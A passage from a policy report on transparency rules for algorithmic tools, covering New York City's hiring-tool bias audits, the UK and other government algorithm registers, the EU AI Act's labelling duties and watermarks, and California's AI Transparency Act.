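The ratio for Black applicants is 34% divided by 40%, or 0.85. Employers usually compare this ratio with 0.8, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, has generally treated a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. The auditor must repeat the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. The audit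 doesn't cover age or disability.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, rather than the share selected. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 75 of them are men, it has selected 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The ratio for interviews is then 0.33, but the employer doesn't have to publish it.

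### Small groups and missing data

The chain's figure for Native American applicants is almost meaningless because selecting just one more of the 20 would have raised their ratio from 0.75 to 0.88. An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but must still report the number of applicants and their selection rate. In the audits that Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) collected for *Null Compliance*, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

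The 2% threshold depends on a group's share of the data rather than its size, so it doesn't remove every unreliable figure. One of the city's worked examples includes four Pacific Islander women among 168 applicants. They make up 2.4%, so the auditor has to report their ratio of 0.67, although it would have been 1.00 if one more of them had scored above the median.

Missing data can matter even for large groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how far it could move a ratio. They assumed that everyone of unknown race belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them:

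lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

The selection rate for the chain's Black applicants could be as low as 102 ÷ 400, or 25.5%, or as high as 202 ÷ 400, or 50.5%. If the rate for white applicants stays at 40%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.26. This range assumes that all 100 people are Black, which is unlikely, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge about their own assumption. But if only 25 are, which would match Black people's share of the other applicants, and the program rejected all 25, the ratio would still fall to 0.78.

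The chain knows how many of the 100 it selected. Publishing that number would narrow the range considerably, but the rule requires only the total.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Of these audits, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several had more applicants with missing data than without. When the researchers applied their formulas, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

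Auditors differed even on the basic arithmetic of impact ratios. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group.

A summary may also contain little information about the employer that posts it. The rule lets employers pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from that employer. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seem to have published some identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue. An employer without enough data of its own can use test data instead, and at least one auditor used random numbers as applicants' scores, which can't show how a tool treats real people.

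### Searching 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a motivated applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

These numbers are low, but nobody can turn them into a rate of lawbreaking. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it. An employer with no audit on its website might:

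- use no such tool, or not know about the law
- have decided that its tool isn't covered
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it chose not to publish
- have posted the audit where the students didn't look.

Missing notices are just as ambiguous. Employers can email them to applicants, and the students didn't apply for any jobs.

The wording on "substantially assisting" a decision gives employers a lot of discretion. If the supermarket chain bases 40% of its decision on the program's score, 30% on a manager's reading of the CV and 30% on references, the law applies. A rival that uses the same program but gives the score 30% and the manager's reading 40% doesn't need an audit or a notice. An applicant to both would see no difference and would have no formal way to challenge the rival's decision that it was exempt.

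Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. That may well be true of most of them, but an employer avoiding the law would probably give the same answer. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings probably apply less to shops, warehouses and restaurants.

### The state checks the city's work

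In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). State auditors made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible for enforcement. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about a tool if nobody has told them about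 it. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The auditors then repeated the department's check of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and the public posting. One company could have several problems, so this doesn't mean that 17 companies broke the law. All 32 came from lists of employers with published audits, made by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Since these companies had at least tried to comply, a check of those that had published nothing might well find more problems.

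The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, track whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

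The department can hardly cite a lack of evidence when it chooses not to look for any. Wright and colleagues earlier wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it has this power but rarely uses it.

Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine has promised to regulate AI by enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. These changes make stricter enforcement more likely,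 but there seem to be no public reports of a fine under Local Law 144 so far.

### Who gains from a published ratio

An employer with a poor ratio has good reason not to publish it. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city detected it. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published table would give the plaintiff a first piece of evidence. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

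The published results are consistent with this but don't prove it. In the 2023 reports, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to, but the second shows that employers do publish some bad results.

Federal enforcement may be less of a threat than when Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024, but private lawsuits remain a risk. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) mentions a June 2026 federal memo arguing that pursuing employers over unequal results alone is contrary to civil rights law.

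Auditors depend on the companies they assess. The independence rule bars an auditor from owning shares in a client, but the client still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who makes those choices strictly may lose business to one who doesn't. Gerchick and colleagues found one firm that declared whether tools had "passed", including some tools for which most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool, though clients may not have published the failures.

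Applicants can do little with a summary. The students often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. A Black applicant to the supermarket chain could learn that the ratio for her group was 0.85, but not whether the program had marked her down, or whether the chain's managers would have treated her better, since the law doesn't require figures for human decisions. If she objects to the program, her only option may be to look for another job.

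### What the law achieved

Wright and colleagues sharply criticise the law, but they also argue that it forces employers to measure the results of their tools, discuss how they use them and ask whether they need them at all. One company told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That would reduce bias from software, but it could increase discrimination overall if the managers making the decisions instead were more biased than the tools. The law has also created a market for auditors and led employers to publish figures that researchers could not otherwise have analysed.

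From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell applicants a tool's name and purpose, the data it uses and the source of that data, but they won't need an audit. Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider a company's own bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test without making them publish the results. An earlier requirement to give the main reasons for a rejection, which legislators dropped, would probably have helped applicants more than either state's current rules.

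New York could fix much of its law without changing the formula. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to file an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city would publish all the audits in one place. Together, these changes would largely end null compliance, because an employer that used a ranking tool without an audit on file would be breaking the law. The city would still have to find out which employers use these tools.

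## The UK government's register of algorithmic tools

The UK government keeps a central, public list on its website, GOV.UK, of software that public bodies use. Researchers proposed a similar list for New York's bias audits, but the UK entries are descriptions rather than audits. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), by the Government Digital Service team that runs the register, gives several examples. One tool picks out garages whose vehicle tests may break the rules, another issues energy bill rebates automatically, and a third helps Camden Council in London find tenants who are falling behind on rent.

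### Origin and design

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the form public bodies fill in for each tool. The government published it in November 2021, the year after a scandal over exam grades. Pupils had missed their exams because of the pandemic, and an algorithm estimated their grades in a way that favoured private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that sharing information earlier could have reduced some of the harm in cases like this.

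Officials tested the form with public bodies in 2022 and discussed it with nearly 100 people from the private sector, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation. They also commissioned BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of what citizens wanted, whose participants wanted information that was easy to find and understand. But most people might never look for it themselves. The Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* reports that members of the public mainly wanted specialists to be able to examine the tools on their behalf.

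The form therefore has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short description for the general public, and Tier 2 gives more detail for readers such as journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. The official guidance, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), includes a complete record for an invented tool that allocates secondary school places in the fictional "Y Council":

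| Part of the record | What it covers | Entry for the school places tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Name, short description, website, contact address | Assigns places under the council's published admissions criteria |
| Tier 2: owner | Team, senior official responsible, suppliers, how the body bought the tool | Head of Education Division; AI Tools UK developed the tool after an open procurement |
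| Tier 2: reasons | Scope, benefits, previous process, alternatives | Replaces spreadsheets that depended on one employee; saves five people four weeks' work |
| Tier 2: decisions | Role of the tool and of staff, scale, training, appeals | Recommends about 3,000 places a year; staff can override it |
| Tier 2: technology and data | Models, test results, datasets, sensitive information | One model estimates travel times and another applies the criteria; the data includes religion and disability |
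| Tier 2: risks | Possible problems, precautions, impact assessments | Estimated travel times may be wrong; links to data protection and equality assessments |

The fourth version of the form, released in May 2025, separates the data used to develop a model from the data the model processes afterwards. It is also better suited to bought-in tools and large language models.

### What three readers could learn

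A mother whose daughter missed her first-choice school could learn from this record that software had recommended the place and that staff had reviewed the allocations. Parents can check the estimated travel times before they apply and query any that look wrong. The mother has two weeks to appeal, but she will probably succeed only if the council applied its criteria incorrectly. The record covers all 3,000 children, so she can't learn from it what happened in her daughter's case. The tool generates a brief explanation of each allocation for the case officer, but the record doesn't show whether parents receive it.

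A journalist would find in the record the supplier's name, the job title of the official responsible and links to the two assessments. She would also learn that the council counts how often staff override the tool and how many appeals succeed. The record doesn't include these figures, but she would know to request them under freedom of information law.

Another council could find out what the tool replaced, how much time it saved and whom to email about it, but not its price or whether it had reduced errors, which was one of the main reasons for introducing it.

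The test results have other gaps. The travel-time model is a proprietary neural network, and the example includes no measure of its accuracy. For the other model, the council requires "demographic parity" above 0.85 for sex and religion, meaning that different groups must get their preferred schools at similar rates. The record doesn't show how the council calculates this. If it uses a ratio, like New York's impact ratio, and 80% of girls get a preferred school, more than 68% of boys must get one too. The record includes no such test for disability. Officials wrote this example to show colleagues how to fill in the form, so real records may well contain less.

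### Who must publish, and what they can leave out

The government made records compulsory for central departments in February 2024. It published the detailed rules that December in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The rules also cover arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Local councils don't have to publish records, though some do.

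A tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people. This test is broader than New York's because it covers any tool that meaningfully assists a decision, including one that only sorts cases for staff to examine. How a public body uses a tool matters more than how complex the tool is. For example, a program that turns handwriting into text needs a record if it reads application forms, because misreading some people's handwriting could affect their chances, but not if it only digitises an archive. A model that forecasts overall demand for a service is usually exempt too, because it doesn't affect decisions about particular people.

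The rules on what departments can withhold follow the Freedom of Information Act. An official considers how the department would respond if somebody requested the complete record under the Act. If it would release the whole record, it publishes it. If it would redact some details, it removes them or describes them more generally, and it can mark an empty field as exempt and give the reason. It publishes nothing only in the rare cases where it couldn't confirm that the tool exists.

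This approach saves departments from learning a second set of rules, but it means the register contains little that people couldn't obtain through a specific request. Its main advantage is that it tells people which tools exist, since they can't easily request information about a tool they have never heard of.

### Writing and clearing a record

Each central department has a named contact who finds the tools that need records. A separate lead usually writes each record, with help from the staff who use the tool, its developers and any supplier. Lawyers, data ethics specialists, press officers and senior managers may all need to approve the text. According to the UK government's guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Finding the information and getting approval could easily take longer.

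Suppliers may refuse to share details they consider commercially sensitive. The guidance advises officials to take suppliers through the questions and explain that general answers are enough. The UK government's policy is firmer. It warns that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of the register. It also tells public bodies to state their expectations when they invite bids, which is good advice because a department has much more bargaining power before it signs a contract. By November 2025, ministers were saying that suppliers were required to provide information for records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), which reproduces answers to parliamentary questions.

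The central team checks that the finished record is clearly written and that the author has completed every applicable field. The guidance states that this is not a check on the tool itself. The team could send back a record with no test results, but it would probably not notice incorrect results.

Bodies must publish a record once a tool reaches the pilot stage. The guidance recommends reviewing the record every few months, and GOV.UK archives earlier versions. When a body stops using a tool, it should mark the record as retired. A parent, for example, could still find out which software had allocated school places in an earlier year.

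### The Public Accounts Committee's criticism

Hardly any public bodies used the form while it was voluntary. Computer Weekly reports that the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found in March 2024 that only eight of 32 organisations "always or usually" complied with the standard. The register held seven records at the time, so some of those eight may have overstated their compliance, unless they had few tools that needed a record.

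A year later, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises public spending, said that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. Its report *Use of AI in Government* (2025) noted that the register had only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government made them compulsory. The committee asked the technology department to report on compliance within six months.

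The government accepted the recommendation. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), it promised to publish records by the end of the year for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025, and it later reported meeting this target. But the target excluded tools identified after March, as well as arm's-length bodies, which include many of the organisations people deal with directly, such as the prison service and the Land Registry.

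KBY Technologies' *UK Government AI Register*, the most recent count, found that 22 of the 38 records added in 2026 were for tools that use large language models. The proportion in 2025 was 29 out of 100. The table shows how the register has grown:

| Date | Records | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2022 pilots | 6 | OECD OPSI |
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
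| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| December 2026 | 161 | KBY Technologies |

The number of records barely changed between the pilots and March 2024, then rose more than twentyfold. The requirement clearly made a difference, but not immediately. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who helped departments adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that teams don't necessarily submit their records straight after agreeing to in a meeting. Her team introduced the requirement in phases and worked with departments' chief data officers to find the tools.

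### How many tools are missing

Nobody can say what share of the government's tools the 161 records cover. Two months after the deadline for the 2025 target, a minister told Parliament that no single compulsory system counts every AI tool in use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). By contrast, the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that meeting the target provides "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

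Other figures give only a rough idea of how many tools the register should list. Computer Weekly mentions hundreds of government contracts related to AI, but one contract can cover several tools, and many tools never affect the public. In the National Audit Office's survey of 87 public bodies, 37% had already deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. These figures suggest that the register's seven records in March 2024 were far too few, but they are too old to show how complete the register is now.

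Departments decide which of their own tools need a record, so outsiders can't tell why a tool is missing from the register. This is a milder form of New York's null compliance problem. The government could reduce the uncertainty by asking each department to publish how many tools it had assessed and how many it had ruled out, with reasons.

The requirement to publish is government policy rather than law. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2023 about legal duties, the government replied that the standard was still evolving (Parallel Parliament). The government now relies mainly on its control of spending to get records published. Before a team receives money for a relevant tool, it must commit to publishing a record. This is a stronger incentive than a reminder from the central team, but the spending checks apply only above certain amounts, and a team can receive the money before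 it has published anything. The checks also give the government little influence over older tools that need no new funding.

### Registers in the Netherlands and Canada

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm, and the scandal had brought down a government. Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies all publish entries there, which suits residents who deal with their town hall more often than with a ministry. But public bodies had no general legal duty to take part when the register began, so readers also can't tell from it which tools are missing.

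Canada ties publication more closely to approval. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire that covers topics such as the type of decision, the people it affects and the data. The resulting score determines which of four impact levels applies to the system. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as expert review and a human making the final decision. The department must also publish the results.

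The British form has no such levels. The Met Office filled in the same form for its weather-forecasting supercomputer as a department would for a benefits tool, and completing it does not change what either has to do next. The Canadian questionnaire is more useful for deciding whether and how to use a system, but departments answer it about their own projects, so they have some reason to understate the risks.

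Australia's approach shows the value of a central list. Its government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but researchers found that many of the statements were hard to find or not very informative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### Who reads the records

There is very little evidence about who reads the British register. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data told the Open Government Partnership that civil society groups can use the records to tell the public where the government uses algorithms. He also said the register isn't enough to earn people's trust, and that governments need to ask different communities what limits they want on AI. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, published in September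 2026, still describes the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable.

The Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it analysed published records to judge how well they increase public understanding and trust. It doesn't give the results on its progress page. Analysing the records could reveal confusing language or empty fields, but measuring their effect on trust would require asking people who had read them.

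There also seem to be no public reports of a record leading to a successful challenge or a change to a tool. Some effects would be hard to see, such as a team fixing a problem it noticed while filling in the form, but others would be easy to count. Departments already track freedom of information requests, so they could report how many mention a record. The central team could publish visit counts for each page, and the form could have a field for changes a body made after a complaint or an outside question.

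## Labels on chatbots and AI-generated content

A label can reach people who wouldn't think to check a public register, such as someone asking customer service a question or scrolling past a picture. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets out four duties to inform people in situations like these. The table is based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

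| Duty | Who must act | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | It is already obvious |
| Mark AI-generated or altered audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing; changes that don't substantially alter the original |
| Tell people that a system is inferring their emotions, or sorting them into groups, from biometric data such as their faces | Deployer | Only those for investigating crime |
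| Label deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for; lighter rules for art and satire |

All four duties have exceptions for investigating crime. Only the marking duty starts later for older systems, so a chatbot already on the market that also makes pictures had to identify itself from August but could leave its pictures unmarked until 2 December.

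Article 50 requires that people get the information in a "clear and distinguishable manner", no later than their first contact with the system or content. Companies got detailed advice on this requirement quite late. The Commission published draft guidelines on 8 May 2026 and a voluntary code of practice on 10 June. It approved the text of the final guidelines on 20 July, but they would not apply until it had formally adopted them in every language (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). They appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, more than three months after the duties began (InfoEUROPA, *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa*, 2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

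### When a chatbot must identify itself

The European Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly. It applies only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that the system is AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot doesn't, because customers may think a person is writing the replies.

One prominent notice at the start is usually enough to tell people that a chatbot is AI, but AI companions and systems that give health or financial advice will probably need to remind them. A company can't rely solely on its terms and conditions, on calling the chatbot an "assistant", or on a general statement that its services use AI when its website offers many services. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

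An AI agent that emails a restaurant to book a table has to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Providers can't always predict whom an agent will contact, so they should design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

A harder case is when an employee uses AI to draft replies to customers. The company doesn't have to tell customers about the AI if the employee properly reviews each reply before sending it. It isn't enough that a human could step in. But the guidelines don't specify how long a proper review of a chat message takes. A company could have one employee approve hundreds of drafts an hour, and customers would have no way of knowing.

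### What counts as a deepfake

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI-generated picture of a town's bridge under floodwater is a deepfake even if the person who made it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

The European Commission also includes people and things that don't exist but plausibly could, so a realistic picture of an imaginary bridge would count, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. This is a sensible way to prevent deception, but it stretches the meaning of "existing". A company fined over a picture of an invented person could argue that the Act doesn't cover it, and a court might agree.

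The Commission's examples from advertising and film show how fine the distinctions are:

- A car maker can show a real car against an AI-generated landscape without a label, provided the advert doesn't mislead people about the car. If AI makes the car itself look better than it is, the advert needs a label.
- A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated ancient city needs no label. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor does, though the label can go in the credits.

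Whether AI-generated text needs a label depends mainly on whether a person has checked it. A newspaper that publishes an AI-written summary of an article about a town council decision must label it, unless an editor has reviewed the summary and the publisher takes responsibility for it. The review must include checking the facts; correcting the grammar isn't enough. If the newspaper uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor approves the text, it loses the exception.

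Readers of an unlabelled article can't tell whether a person wrote it, an editor checked it or the newspaper broke the law. Outsiders had the same problem with New York employers that published no bias audit. The code of practice makes it harder to investigate which explanation is true, because publishers that sign it don't have to document their review of each article.

The labelling duty also leaves out many of the people who spread deepfakes. A local news website that uses AI to make the picture of the flooded bridge must label it, but a resident who makes and posts the same picture for purely personal reasons doesn't have to. Neither does a website or social media platform that only distributes somebody else's picture, because the Act doesn't treat such a site as a deployer. The picture may then carry only the hidden mark that the generator added.

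### The code's icon

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drafted as independent experts, turns the wording "clear and distinguishable" into design rules. A visible label must include the capital letters "AI" (or the equivalent in another language, where national law requires it), and viewers must be able to notice it without clicking anything. It could go in the top right corner of an image, for example. A video needs the label at the start, after every interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people may join late or share a short clip. An audio deepfake normally needs a spoken disclaimer.

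Deployers can use a free EU icon, which comes in versions for "generated" and "modified" content. In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood icons with an explicit word like these better than icons without one. The code doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference, but the study is due to be made public.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the section for deployers had 219. xAI and the image company Midjourney were not on the list. They can comply in other ways, but should expect more questions from regulators.

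### How signed metadata works

The code requires most images, audio and video to carry two hidden marks, because neither is reliable enough alone. One is signed metadata, a record attached to the file. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The code doesn't require the C2PA standard by name, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news organisations, interprets the code's metadata passages as referring to that standard.

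For the picture of the bridge, the process works roughly like this:

1. The image generator writes a record stating that AI made the picture, perhaps with the name of the system and the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key and attaches it to the file.
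4. A viewer's software checks the signature against the company's public certificate, calculates the hash again and compares the two.

If everything matches, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. But she can only check a record that is still attached, and a screenshot copies the picture without the record.

### How watermarks work

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, the generator makes many pixel changes that are too small to see but form a pattern a detector can recognise.

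Plain text has no file to attach metadata to, so a watermark is the only mark the code requires. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a common method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model chooses each word, a secret rule uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model then slightly favours green words. A reader sees nothing unusual, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green words.

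Suppose each list contains half the vocabulary, and 65% of the words in a text turn out to be green. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the length of the text:

| Words in the text | Green words expected by chance | Green words found | Chance of finding at least that many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 26 | 1 in 25 |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | About 1 in 75,000 |

A teacher who used this threshold on 100 short answers that pupils had written themselves would wrongly suspect about four of the answers. This helps explain why Bontcheva and colleagues exempt texts of fewer than 200 tokens. They also let companies restrict detectors for plain text to verified users, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because the results can be misleading. Paraphrasing weakens the watermark further by replacing many of the green words.

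### Where the marks get lost

The picture of the bridge might pass through several hands before anyone sees it on social media:

| Step | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The generator saves the picture | Present | Present |
| A resident takes a screenshot | Lost | Should survive |
| She crops it and posts it | Already lost | Should survive |
| The platform compresses it | Already lost; platforms can also remove it at this stage | Should survive |
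| Someone redraws it with another AI model to hide its origin | Already lost | May not survive |
| A neighbour sees it in her feed | Nothing to read | Useful only if somebody runs the right detector |

Under the code, watermarks should survive cropping, compression, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. Companies must also test their marks against deliberate attacks. But until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own tests, so marks that one company calls robust may be much weaker than another's.

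Even an intact watermark won't help the neighbour if she doesn't know which company's detector to use. Signatories must offer free detectors, with limited exceptions for small companies that receive large numbers of requests. By 2 February 2027 they must make it easier to find the right one. For example, they could add a readable "signpost" to the content that indicates which detector to use, or build a shared detector. Until then, she might have to try one company's tool after another. If none of them found a mark, she still wouldn't know whether the picture was real.

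The platform could check the picture and display a label much more easily. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

Tests from before the Article took effect suggest that encouragement may not be enough. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, The Washington Post (2025) uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried C2PA metadata. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video wasn't real, and that was in the description. One video can't show how often each platform fails. In a larger test for *Tech platforms promised to label AI content*, Indicator (2025), a publication on digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. Platforms may have improved since, and repeating the larger test would show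 whether the new marks are helping.

Many people who publish AI content don't label it themselves either. Fortune reported in October 2026, citing the Wesleyan Media Project, that most of the AI-made US campaign videos counted that autumn had no AI disclosure. Some of these videos might not need a label under Article 50 if AI supplied only the background.

### California's rewritten law

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, the same month as Article 50. Lawmakers passed it as SB 942 in 2024, amended it with AB 853 in 2025, and changed it again with SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September 2026. The comparison below draws on Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

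| | EU | California since SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Content that providers must mark | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video |
| Information in the hidden mark | That AI generated or altered the content; the code makes further details optional | The same, plus the provider, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier |
| Visible labels | Deployers must label deepfakes and some texts | Providers no longer have to offer them |
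| Free tool for checking content | Required | Required |
| Large online platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Have duties of their own under AB 853 |

SB 942 required providers to offer users the option of adding a visible label to their content, but SB 1000 dropped this requirement. The option probably would have done little to prevent deception, since someone who wanted to pass off a fake picture as real would not choose the label. But it would have given honest users a convenient way to disclose that they had used AI.

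SB 942 covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, so a person could avoid the hidden mark by choosing a less popular tool. SB 1000 also removed that threshold. A two-person company with a public image generator in California now has to provide marks and a checking tool, though it can use another company's checking tool if that tool meets the requirements.

SB 1000 also covers companies that license a generator and then modify it so that it no longer complies. A provider that knows about the change has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the company, which then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers don't have to monitor their licensees, so they may not learn of a violation and have to act on it.

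The rules for platforms could matter most to the neighbour looking at the flooded bridge. From January 2027, AB 853, as passed in 2025, requires large platforms to tell users when a post contains standard data about its origin. It also bans them from knowingly removing that data where this is technically feasible. These rules would help with files that still have their metadata when uploaded, but they wouldn't help much with screenshots.

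### Whether labels change what people believe

*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested several labels with a total of 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the claims that came with misleading AI-generated images, but labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

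Labels also reduce belief in true claims. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

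Participants tended to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines without any human supervision. The EU's separate icon for "modified" content might therefore reduce unfair distrust, if people notice the difference. Unless the publisher added details, though, the icon would not distinguish a minor but meaningful edit from a replaced face.

Labels seem to matter less for arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Telling people that an AI had written them did not significantly change this effect, even though almost everyone believed the label. One possible reason is that people can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas a picture of a flooded bridge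 is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph.

### What happens to everything without a label

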